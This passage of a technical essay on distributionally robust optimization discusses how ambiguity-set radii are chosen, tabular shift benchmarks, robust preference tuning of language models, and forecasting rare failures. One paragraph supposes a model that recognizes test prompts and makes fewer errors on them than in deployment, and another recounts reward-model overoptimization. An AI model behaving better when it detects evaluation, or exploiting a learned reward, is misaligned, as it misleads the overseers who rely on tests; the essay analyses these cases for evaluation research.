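Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a similar result for classification with f-divergence balls. If the loss counts mistakes, DRO with any such ball ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate, as it does with the chi-square ball, so it chooses the same classifier as ERM. The exception is when the radius is so large that every classifier has a worst-case error of 100%, and DRO can't distinguish between them.

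For the same reason, a user who tunes a regularization weight by worst-case error on validation data will pick the weight with the lowest ordinary error on those data, whatever the radius.

In practice, developers train classifiers with a graded loss such as the log loss, so Hu and colleagues analysed that case as well. They obtained two results:

- With unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible classifier, DRO still makes the decisions with the lowest error rate on the source distribution, at least for all inputs that occur under the worst-case distribution. This holds for the common classification losses and for differentiable f-divergences.
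- With limited data and any model that outputs a single score, such as a neural network for a yes/no question, every solution that DRO training can settle on is also one for ERM with a steeper loss. The adversary gives more weight to examples with higher losses, which has the same effect on training as a loss that rises faster.

Despite the second result, the two methods can still differ, because a steeper loss can lead a limited model to a different classifier, as when DRO preferred the model with a steady loss of 0.3 to the one with a few very high losses. But training with the steeper loss still fits the model to the source distribution, and it is more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss generally does more harm than good in classification. In regression, the training loss is often the one the user cares about in deployment, so DRO can make the model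 more robust, though outliers remain a problem.

They blame the mismatch between training loss and error rate, and the excessive variety of distributions in the ball. They propose adding assumptions about the structure of the shift. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose we compare the classifier with 5% errors to a second classifier that misclassifies 6% of old patients and 6% of young patients. In a chi-square ball around all the data, the second classifier has the higher worst-case error at every radius below 19. If only the share of old patients can change, the first classifier's worst-case error is 5% + 3%·√r and the second's stays at 6%. DRO then selects the second classifier once r exceeds 0.11, at which point the share of old patients could exceed 20%.

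Group DRO's gains on Waterbirds and CelebA came from this kind of restriction, since its adversary can change only the proportions of labelled groups.

### Splitting a performance drop into parts

A user has to know what kind of shift to expect to restrict the adversary sensibly. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a way to find out after a model has failed, by dividing the rise in its loss into parts due to covariate shift and a part due to Y|X shift. This requires enough labelled target data to evaluate the model, but not necessarily enough to train a new one.

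The source and target distributions may contain different inputs, and one can compare the right answers only on inputs that both contain. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives each input a probability proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its probabilities in the source and the target. This favours inputs that are common in both. They estimate the shared distribution by reweighting the two samples with a source-versus-target classifier like the one Ai and Ren use.

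Suppose 10% of patients are old in the source and 30% in the target. The error rate rises from 14% to 17% on old patients and from 4% to 7% on young ones, so the overall rate doubles from 5% to 10%. In the shared distribution, 16% of patients are old. The rise of five points then has three parts:

1. Moving from the source to the shared distribution, with the source's error rates, raises the error from 5% to 5.6%. This is covariate shift towards harder cases that the model has often seen.
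2. Changing to the target's error rates, with the mix of patients fixed, raises it from 5.6% to 8.6%. This is Y|X shift.
3. Moving from the shared distribution to the target raises it from 8.6% to 10%. This is covariate shift towards cases that are rare or absent in the source.

Each part of the shift calls for a different response. A developer can reweight the training data for harder but familiar cases. Y|X shift may require new labels or features, and unfamiliar cases require data about them. Knowing only that the shift's chi-square distance is 0.46, measured on age and errors, would not help the developer choose among these responses.

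Cai and colleagues apply the method to a model that predicts employment, whose accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. How the method splits this drop depends on how one defines the shared distribution. Other definitions are reasonable, although they found that the choice had little effect on their qualitative conclusions. The method also requires labels from the target, so it can't be used to set a radius for the first deployment.

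### Natural shifts in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this method to ask which kind of shift is common in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has 22 settings, each with one source, such as California, and several possible targets, such as the other states. The data come from five tabular data sets on American incomes, health insurance, house moves, road accidents and taxi rides. Among 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2%. (Their introduction gives a figure of 80%.)

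They examined seven pairs closely, chosen to cover a wide range of shifts. The table's last column gives the R² between source and target accuracy across 22 methods with 200 configurations each. An R² of 1 would mean that source accuracy predicts target accuracy perfectly.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
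| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The best model on the source is usually also good on the target when covariate shift dominates, but the source ranking predicts performance on the target much less well when Y|X shift dominates. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of the Y|X shift. They expect less Y|X shift in images and text, where the input usually contains the information needed to determine Y.

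Liu and colleagues tested five DRO methods, among them chi-square DRO and Group DRO. The methods were competitive in three of the seven settings (New York to Bogotá, Mississippi to Hawaii, and younger to older Californians) and underperformed in the other four. Two of the three successes had almost pure Y|X shift and the third had none, so the type of shift doesn't explain when DRO works. The results varied greatly with the configuration. They suggest that this is because the adversary changes the training distribution without any information about the target. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, validation data from the target notably improved the DRO models, while three selection rules that used only source data gave similar results to one another.

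The comparison was not entirely fair to DRO, because Liu and colleagues trained the DRO models as neural networks, while the methods for imbalanced data and fairness mostly used XGBoost, a tree-based method that is strong on tabular data. Tree ensembles had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did, so they may simply have fitted the source better.

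The study's most instructive experiment added English proficiency to the income data, a feature that plausibly affects earnings differently in California and Puerto Rico. The fall in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. For a model with an accuracy of about 81% in California, the smallest chi-square radius that could cover the fall went from about 0.07 to 0.003. Yet adding a feature can never reduce the f-divergence between two full distributions, because the new data contain everything that the old data did. The divergence between the two places therefore stayed the same or grew, while the fall in accuracy shrank by four fifths. Adding the same feature made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

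*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the study, and Li and colleagues cite its 2026 journal version. Its August 2025 revision covers eight data sets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Y|X shifts were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class and the way of selecting settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. This is strong evidence against the idea that a well-chosen radius is the key to robustness on tabular data, but it is not an independent replication because the same four researchers conducted both studies.

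*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) builds a benchmark with more shift settings and makes the more pessimistic point that the source data may contain little information about the target. It uses a language model to encode each table row together with information about its context, which adds outside knowledge that no radius around the source data could supply.

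### Limiting a change in one mechanism

A user who knows which process will change can let the adversary alter only that process. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) illustrate this in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* with a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. An ordered test is itself a sign of disease, so the model may fail if doctors change their testing policy.

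The user specifies which variable's probabilities will change (here, whether a doctor orders a test) and which variables those probabilities depend on (age and disease). The adversary can then add a number δ to the log-odds of testing, with separate values for sick and healthy patients, but can change nothing else. A bound on δ replaces the radius. Without a bound, the worst case is an absurd policy in which doctors test all healthy patients and no sick ones. According to Thams and colleagues, protecting every subpopulation of 20% can lead to the same policy.

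Suppose 10% of patients are sick, and doctors test 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The classifier's error rate is 5% on tested sick patients, 50% on untested sick ones, 16% on tested healthy ones and 1% on untested healthy ones, which gives 5% overall. If each δ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the odds of testing can change by a factor of at most 1.65. In the worst case, doctors test 71% of the sick and 29% of the healthy, which raises the error rate to 6.7%. This shift has a chi-square distance of 0.053 from the sample. A chi-square ball of that radius has a worst-case error of 10%, because it also contains every other shift of that size.

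A clinician can judge whether a change in the odds by a factor of 1.65 is plausible, but she probably has no view on a chi-square distance. Somebody still has to choose the bound on δ, however. When δ has several components, Thams and colleagues measure its size by its length, so the bound is itself a radius, but in units that people understand.

The worst δ is also hard to find, because the expected loss can have many local peaks. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of δ, which is accurate only for small shifts. For a model that classifies gender from images, their method found more damaging shifts than reweighting the data did, and took much less time. It evaluates an existing model but does not train one.

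### Moving the centre with partial knowledge

Sometimes a user knows a few facts about the target without knowing what causes the shift. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, give the example of a heart disease study with too many elderly men, where the average age in the general population is known to lie between 40 and 45. They proceed as follows:

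1. Consider only distributions that agree with the known facts.
2. Among these, find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the sample, and use it as the nominal distribution. If the fact is an average age, this amounts to multiplying each patient's weight by e^(λ · age) for a suitable λ.
3. Solve a DRO problem over a KL ball around the new centre, again restricted to distributions that agree with the facts.

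The known facts account for the shift, and the radius covers only sampling error. The radius sets how fast the chance of an invalid certificate decays as the sample grows, as in Van Parys and colleagues' result for data without a shift.

Suppose the ages in the study follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The nearest distribution that agrees with the known range has a mean of 45 and is 1.125 nats away. Within a KL ball of that radius around the original sample, the worst-case error rate of the classifier with 5% errors would be 59%. If the ball is centred on the shifted distribution instead, a radius of about 0.0003 nats is enough to cover sampling error in 10,000 examples.

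This method is weak because it assumes that the target is the nearest distribution that agrees with the facts. If younger patients in the general population also have different symptoms from the younger patients in the study, the new centre is wrong and the small radius will not cover the error. Sutter and colleagues prove that their method can represent any shift that only reweights the source, given a suitable choice of facts. However, the choice that works for every shift is the average log ratio between the source and target distributions, and a user who could calculate that ratio would already know the shift. Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary, unknown shift "in general hopeless".

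### Letting a generative model limit the adversary

A mechanism or a useful average is hard to name for images or sensor readings. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, instead train a generative model on the source data and let the adversary adjust the model's parameters. One version uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic data by removing random noise in steps.

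The adversary searches for generator parameters that produce data on which the model being trained has a high loss. These parameters must keep the generator's reconstruction loss on the source data below a limit ε, which replaces the radius. The reconstruction loss measures how well the generator can recover the source data. Wen and Yang prove that the KL divergence of the source from the generated data is then at most ε plus terms that do not depend on the adversary's choice.

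The method uses the reversed KL divergence, which stays finite when the generator produces inputs that the source lacks. If 5% of the generated data are entirely new and the rest are distributed like the source, the divergence is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, however strange the new data are. The divergence therefore doesn't keep the new data realistic, and the method relies on the generator for that. Wen and Yang argue that practical approximations of Wasserstein methods include many unrealistic distributions.

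The method needs enough data to train a good generator. A generator trained on scans from one machine may produce few images like those from another machine, whatever the limit on reconstruction loss. Wen and Yang report better results on shifted data than other DRO methods that use generative models, in both time-series prediction and image classification. But a hospital would find that limit no easier to choose than a chi-square radius.

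### What a ball still guarantees

One argument for the ball is that these methods can fail when their assumptions are wrong. A ball's certificate is valid whenever the target lies inside the ball, even if the target does not resemble the worst-case distribution. In the testing example, suppose the hospital also replaces its laboratory equipment, and the error rate on tested healthy patients rises from 16% to 20%. The overall error rate becomes 7.7%, which exceeds the 6.7% certified by the parametric set. The chi-square distance rises only from 0.053 to 0.057, so a ball of radius 0.06 contains the target with or without the equipment change, and its certificate of 10.3% still holds.

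There is a good argument for using a ball when nobody knows what will change, but the resulting bound can be very loose. In their comparison of conformal prediction and Wasserstein DRO, Long and colleagues tested prediction sets on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. The ordinary method fell further below its 90% coverage target as the corruptions grew more severe, while methods that allowed for a shift kept higher coverage. But the methods with only one radius to adjust, which limits how far any probability mass can move, produced larger prediction sets, some of them too large to be informative. The best coverage came from an ambiguity set based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which has one parameter for how far most of the mass can move and another for the share that can move anywhere.

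The argument also justifies only the certificate, but many people use DRO to train better models. For them, it matters whether the worst case resembles the target, because DRO gives up performance elsewhere to do well on the worst case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts often do not point in the worst-case direction, and that DRO then sacrifices performance to protect against distributions that never occur. In WhyShift and its successor, DRO did not generally improve accuracy.

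Most of these experiments chose settings on source data, which favours a small radius. DRO did better when Liu and colleagues tuned it on target data, but tree ensembles also improved substantially with the same information. The benefit therefore came at least partly from having target data rather than from the ambiguity set.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

The benchmarks so far leave part of the dispute open, because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and not whether certificates held. A better test would use many source–target pairs with labels on both sides and would compare balls with structured sets in four steps:

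1. Use some of the pairs to set each method's limit, whether it is a radius or a bound on δ, so that the certificate holds for 90% of them.
2. On the remaining pairs, record how often each certificate holds and how far it lies above the actual loss.
3. Train models with each ambiguity set and with ERM, using the same model class and the same number of configurations, and compare their losses on the targets.
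4. Report the results separately for pairs where covariate shift dominates and pairs where Y|X shift dominates.

The experts should specify the structured sets before seeing the targets, since otherwise they could choose sets that fit the answer. With 172 independent pairs, a coverage of 90% would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Pairs that share a source are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

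If the ball's certificates were nearly as tight as those of the structured sets at the same coverage, a single distance would be enough for certification, and users would not need to describe the shift. If the ball needed a radius so large that its certificates approached 100%, the critics' objection would hold in practice as well as in theory. The two parts of the test could also have different results, with the ball giving useful certificates but no better models. On the evidence so far, this is the most likely outcome, at least for tabular data.

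## Whether any radius fits the deployment of general-purpose models

Benchmarks such as WhyShift fix the task, for example predicting income in one state and then in another, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed task. People ask it to translate letters, write code and interpret blood tests, in proportions that nobody sets, and its developer trains and tests it before most of them have used it. A radius fits such a deployment only if the ball around the developer's data contains the distribution of real use and the certificate at that radius is still low enough to be informative.

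Researchers have mostly applied DRO to language models in preference tuning, where a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. Its loss for a pair is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how much more the training has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the other.

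### Radii in published preference tuning

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which uses a KL ball to handle wrong preference labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts a KL ball (KLDPO) or a Wasserstein ball (WDPO) around the preference data to handle users with different preferences. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, the share of probability mass that has to move, to handle different prompts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) puts its ball around the reward model.

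| Method | Distance | Radius or penalty | How they picked it | Shift they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO (Wu and colleagues) | KL | Penalty of 1.0 | Default after comparing several values | 0% to 40% of training labels flipped |
| KLDPO (Xu and colleagues) | KL | Penalty of 0.005 to 0.1 | No stated rule | Other mixtures of reward functions; six leaderboard tasks |
| WDPO (Xu and colleagues) | Wasserstein, on embeddings | Penalty of 0.005 or 0.01 | No stated rule | Same as KLDPO |
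| Robust reward model (Mandal and colleagues) | Total variation | 0.1 to 1.0 | Sweep; 0.2 did best on the test benchmark | A different benchmark |
| Robust DPO (Mandal and colleagues) | Total variation | 0.1 to 1.0 | Sweep; 0.8 and 0.4 did best on two test benchmarks | Two different benchmarks |
| Regret optimization (Wang and colleagues) | Wasserstein, between reward models | Changes during training | Rule based on how far the model has drifted | A stronger reward model as judge |

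The researchers created every shift in the table by choosing a benchmark, a reward function or a rate of label noise. None of these radii is based on a measured distance between the training data and what users ask. In pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns to predict text, some developers reweight data sets according to the current loss. Mandal and colleagues point out that, unlike DRO, these methods don't account for the distance to the target distribution.

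The penalties are hard to compare with radii. For a KL ball, Wu and colleagues take the radius to be the variance of the loss divided by twice the square of the penalty, which is exact for normally distributed losses. If the losses in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.01, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a radius of 0.005 nats, and a penalty of 0.005 to a radius of 2 nats. For the classifier with 5% errors, those radii would allow error rates of up to 7.3% and 82%. Xu and colleagues used penalties across this range for models of different sizes, so readers can't tell from the penalties how large a shift each model was trained against.

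The WDPO penalty coefficient is even further from a radius. It multiplies the root mean square of the loss gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the model's internal representation of the text. The theorem behind this form assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, which suits sampling error but not a lasting shift. In their code, Xu and colleagues also replace the root mean square with the mean square, because small batches make the original too noisy. This makes the penalty term five times as large when the gradient has size 5, and a fifth as large when it has size 0.2.

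Robust training did help in their experiments. They trained a small model on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the training and evaluation preferences matched and got much worse as they diverged, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable. On the leaderboard tasks, KLDPO improved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores in instruction following (from 0.62 to 0.75) and mathematics (from 0.03 to 0.22) but lowered its score in multi-step reasoning (from 0.44 to 0.36).

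Dr. DPO uses its ball in the opposite direction from ordinary DRO, giving less weight to pairs with high loss. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another, whose label has been flipped, has a loss of 1.0. With a penalty of 0.1, the first pair gets a weight of about 2 and the second a weight of about 0. An adversary would choose the reverse, although they describe this as a worst case. Discounting the hard pair makes sense when its label is wrong, and with 40% of labels flipped the method raised preference accuracy from 55.2% to 58.8%. But the radius here measures how much of the data the method may discount, so it gives no protection if hard prompts become more common after release.

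### What the total variation sweep shows

Mandal and colleagues report results at every radius they tried, which shows how much the choice matters. They trained on the Unified-Feedback data set and tested on held-out data from the same set and on three other benchmarks. All scores are percentages for a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
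|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best radius is 0.2 for the reward model, 0.4 for DPO on MT-Bench and 0.8 for DPO on HHH Alignment. (The paper's text gives 0.5 for MT-Bench, which is not among the radii it lists.) The reward model gains 0.6 points at 0.2, about one standard error, and loses 11 points at 0.4. DPO's gain of 3.3 points on MT-Bench is more convincing. But DPO also improved steadily with the radius on Unified-Feedback, where the test data have the same source as the training data, so part of the benefit must come from something other than protection against shift.

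The ball can't explain the gains on the other benchmarks either. At a total variation radius of 0.2, at most 20% of the deployment prompts can be ones that the training distribution never produces. If none of the test prompts occurs in the training distribution, the distance between the two is 1. Only the ball of radius 1 then contains the test distribution, and at that radius the reward model scored no better than guessing. The results at smaller radii are empirical, and no certificate applies to them.

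The effect of a given radius also depends on the batch size. The algorithm centres the ball on each small batch of training examples, and at radius 1 the adversary puts all the weight on the worst example in the batch. If the model has an error rate of 5%, the average worst-case error that training works against at this radius is 56% for batches of 16 examples and 96% for batches of 64, because these are the chances that a batch contains at least one mistake.

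### KL divergence adds up over tokens

Almost every prompt is new, so the chi-square and KL divergences of real use from a sample of past prompts are infinite. A developer can make them finite by fitting a language model to the past prompts and centring the ball on that model, because a language model gives every possible text some positive probability, but they then grow with the length of the text.

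A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum, over all positions, of the expected divergence between their predictions for the next token. Suppose this expected divergence is 0.01 nats at each position. That is a small change, about the same as raising a token's probability from 50% to 57%. Over 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 10 nats.

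A short argument shows how much a ball of that radius contains.

1. Take any event that has probability p under the nominal distribution, such as a response that includes instructions for making a poison.
2. Keep only the texts in which the event occurs, and divide their probabilities by p so that they sum to 1. The event is certain under the new distribution.
3. The ratio of new to old probability is 1/p for every remaining text, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p).
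4. The new distribution therefore lies in the ball whenever p is at least e^(−r).

| Tokens | Total divergence at 0.01 nats a token | Smallest nominal probability that can become 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 nat | 37% |
| 500 | 5 nats | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 0.0045% |
| 10,000 | 100 nats | 4 × 10^(−44) |

At 1,000 tokens, a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 20,000 could occur in every conversation under some distribution in the ambiguity set. The certified bound on the failure rate is therefore 100% for any failure that the developer is likely to have seen in testing. The chi-square divergence grows faster with length. If tokens are independent and the divergence is 0.02 per token, which is roughly the same small change, it reaches about 400 million over 1,000 tokens.

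Real drift may well be larger than 0.01 nats a token, and a developer with logs can find a lower bound on it. Suppose a model fitted to the evaluation prompts has a loss of 2.5 nats a token on fresh user prompts, while a model fitted to earlier user prompts has a loss of 2.3. No model can have a lower expected loss than the true distribution, so the divergence of real use from the first model is at least 0.2 nats a token, or 20 nats for a prompt of 100 tokens. A certificate requires an upper bound, which this method doesn't give.

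One possible reply is to limit each token separately instead of the whole text. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) does something close to this, with KL and chi-square balls over spans of tokens, and tests the result on mathematics and coding under shift. How much a limit of 0.01 nats at each token helps depends on the failure. Consider two failures that both have a nominal probability of 1% in a response of 1,000 tokens:

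- The model either refuses or complies, and one token decides which. The adversary can raise the probability of complying from 1% to about 2.7%.
- The model can write a harmful word at any position, with a probability of 0.001% each time. The adversary can raise that to 0.23% at each position, which gives a 90% chance of at least one harmful word in the response.

A limit per token therefore protects well against the first failure but hardly at all against the second. With a single ball of 10 nats around whole responses, both failures could become certain.

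### Distances between embeddings

A Wasserstein ball can include new prompts, but text has no natural unit of distance. Researchers usually measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. Their scale differs between models, so a radius chosen using one model's embeddings has no meaning for another's.

Changing the embedding can also change which shifts the ball contains. Suppose one embedding places a prompt 3 units from its French translation and 0.1 units from the same prompt with a different drug dose. A radius of 0.5 then covers a change of dose in every prompt but a change of language in only a sixth of them. If a multilingual embedding puts the translation at 0.2 units, the same radius covers translating every prompt into French. Neither embedding is wrong, but a medical assistant needs to treat a change of dose as large. *Mathematical Programming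 in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, makes the same criticism of Wasserstein preference tuning, that the transport cost may not match what people consider similar. Mandal and colleagues say the field still has to develop a distance designed for text.

### Separate radii for users, prompts and preferences

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, replace the single ball with three kinds. One limits how far the proportions of user groups may change, one how far the prompts within each group may move in embedding space, and one how far the preferences within each group may change. With four groups, a developer has to choose nine radii instead of one, but two of the three kinds of radius are in units that the developer could measure.

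The radius for groups is the share of prompts that move from one group to another. If code makes up 30% of prompts in the training data and 45% in the logs, and no other group grows, the distance is 0.15.

The radius for preferences is the largest change in the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. If 70% of annotators in one country and 62% in another prefer the first response, the distance for that pair is 0.08. Flipping the label of a pair with a positive margin m raises the DPO loss by m, from ln(1 + e^(−m)) to ln(1 + e^m), so an adversary who may flip the label with probability ρ adds ρm to the expected loss. The total is lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1, and at that margin the model assigns a 90% probability to the annotator preferring one of the responses. A radius of 0.1 thus discourages the model from assigning more than 90% probability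 to any preference. One result weakly supports a radius of this size. Wu and colleagues mention that rDPO, which assumes a known share of wrong labels, did better on a common set of dialogues when it assumed a share of 0.1.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robustness should apply mainly to preferences, because the developer controls how prompts and responses are collected, while human preferences stay uncertain however much data one collects. This is right about the training data, but in deployment the users write the prompts and the developer controls very little. The prompt radius therefore matters most for a general-purpose model, and it is also the only one without a natural unit.

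### Shifts that the model causes

All the radii so far were chosen on the assumption that the target distribution does not depend on the model. For a language model this assumption often fails, most plainly during training. Wang and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained models against a learned reward model and scored the results with a stronger one. The learned model's score kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then fell. Training had shifted the models toward responses that the learned reward model scored wrongly, so the distance to the relevant distribution depended on how long training had run.

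Wang and colleagues accordingly let the radius depend on the model's drift, measured by KL divergence. Their adversary also chooses the reward function that maximizes the model's regret, meaning its gap to the best model for that same reward function, whereas the adversary in ordinary DRO chooses the one under which the model's responses score worst. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with learned rewards of 1 and 0.6, and the adversary may change the rewards by a total of δ.

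| δ | Probability of the better response, DRO | Probability of the better response, regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |

Once δ exceeds 0.4, DRO ignores the learned ranking and splits its probability evenly, because the adversary always attacks the more likely response. Minimizing regret gives up the ranking gradually, so a mistake in choosing δ does less damage. In the experiments, the peak score under the stronger reward was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods, and 0.79 for DRO. This is a good argument for minimizing regret when the right radius is unknown. However, the analysis assumes that prompts in deployment follow the training distribution, so the radius does not cover a change in what users ask.

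Users change what they ask when the model changes. If a new version writes much better code, people will bring it more and harder programming problems. Logs from the old version, even complete and recent ones, then don't match what people ask the new one. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing the new version to 1% of users first and centring the ball on their conversations. The radius then has to cover only the difference between those users and everyone else, plus later changes. The first release of a new kind of product has no earlier group of users to learn from.

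A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test prompts as tests, makes errors on 1% of those and on 10% of the others, and meets no recognizable tests in deployment. Its error rate is 1.9% on the test and 10% in deployment. A chi-square ball needs a radius of about 0.35 for its worst-case error to reach 10%, and the measured error rate gives no reason to choose that radius. If the model recognizes every test prompt and makes no errors, the worst-case error is 0% at every chi-square radius, because reweighting the prompts cannot introduce errors. A Wasserstein adversary could in principle reveal errors, since it can alter a test prompt until it no longer looks like a test. But it would have to find such a prompt, and the embedding would have to place that prompt near the original.

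### Narrow deployments

The same language model is much easier to certify when a company uses it for one task. For example, it might sort customer emails into five departments with an overall error rate of 5%, while the company keeps a log.

| Department | Share of emails | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 30% | 2% |
| Billing | 25% | 4% |
| Delivery | 20% | 5% |
| Returns | 15% | 8% |
| Legal | 10% | 12% |

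The company calculates the chi-square distance between the mix of departments in each of the last 52 weeks and the average mix, and the largest is 0.03. With 5,000 emails a week, sampling error accounts for only about 0.0008 of that. By the same reasoning as for held-out hospitals, the chance that a comparable new week is further from the average than all 52 is 1 in 53. The usual formula gives the worst error over all mixes within 0.03, with the variance of the departments' error rates replacing the variance of the loss. That variance is 0.00092, so the certificate is 5% + √(0.03 × 0.00092), or 5.5%. A chi-square ball of the same radius around individual emails would give 8.8%.

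This certificate is useful and all its numbers come from records, but it covers only changes in the mix of emails. If the company launches a product absent from the model's training data, the error rates within departments can rise too. The company can check for this by labelling about 160 new emails, which was enough to detect the next hospital's 10% error rate.

If the groups are known but the possible mixes are not, the company can drop the radius and guard against every mix. The certificate is then the error rate of the worst department, 12%. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) use this approach for general-purpose models of tables, which learn from a new data set by reading its labelled rows as examples. In one of their simulations, two large groups make up 90% of the training data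 and the four groups are equally common in the test data. The starting model, TabPFN, had an average accuracy of about 66% over the groups but only about 31% on the worst group. Retraining 0.016% of its parameters with Group DRO reduced this problem, and across five real data sets it substantially raised the average accuracy on the worst group.

These experiments formed groups by clustering the model's embeddings, because true group labels are often missing. This makes the method easier to use, but the guarantee then applies to mixes of the clusters. A second version also allows changes in the inputs but needs two radii, so users again have to choose radii when the shift goes beyond the mix of groups.

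The simulated shift has a chi-square distance of 1.8. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, a ball of that radius around the distribution of individual examples would certify only that the error rate is at most 34%. The shift is large but simple, and a user who knows the groups doesn't need to measure it.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers of general-purpose models often worry less about the average error rate than about failures so rare that testing may miss them. If the test prompts resemble those in deployment, forecasting the number of these failures doesn't require a radius. The forecast is difficult because the test is much smaller than the deployment. A test of 10,000 prompts with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a deployment with 10 million prompts.

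A developer can get more from the same prompts by estimating the probability of failure for each prompt instead of running each one once. If the failure is a specific text, such as a password that the model should keep secret, that probability is the product of the model's next-token probabilities. It can be far too small to observe by sampling. Suppose the results for 10,000 prompts look like this:

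| Probability of failure above | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 |

Each tenfold rise in the probability of failure cuts the number of prompts above that probability to a tenth. If the pattern continues to higher and lower probabilities, 10 million prompts will include about 10 with a probability of failure above 10% and 1 on which the model fails almost every time. The average probability of failure is 0.00017%, so the developer can expect about 17 failures across the 10 million prompts. Running the 10,000 test prompts once each would show no failure 98% of the time.

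The forecast depends on prompts more extreme than any in the test. About 8 of the 17 failures come from prompts with a failure probability above 0.1%, and the test set contains one such prompt. If no prompt in deployment exceeds 0.1%, the forecast is 10 failures. If the number of prompts above that level falls only to a third with each tenfold rise in failure probability, the forecast is about 79. A test on 100,000 prompts would show which pattern holds for one more tenfold rise. The method also works less well for failures that take many forms, such as bad medical advice, because no single product of probabilities gives their likelihood.

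Forecasting extends the test results to more prompts from the same distribution. If deployment prompts come from a different one, the developer still needs a radius to allow for the shift, and the usual balls give loose bounds for rare events. When the failure rate is tiny, a chi-square ball adds far more to it than the rate itself. At a radius of 0.01, the forecast of 17 failures becomes an upper bound of about 1,300. A KL ball of 0.01 nats around whole conversations, which is no more than the drift of a single token in the earlier example, gives a bound of about 17,000.

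A cap on how much more common any prompt can become works better here. If no kind of prompt becomes more than five times as common as in the test, the expected number of failures is at most five times the forecast, or about 86. The developer still has to justify the factor of five, and no such factor is safe when users deliberately search for prompts that make the model fail.

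## What a robustness claim says when the radius is arbitrary

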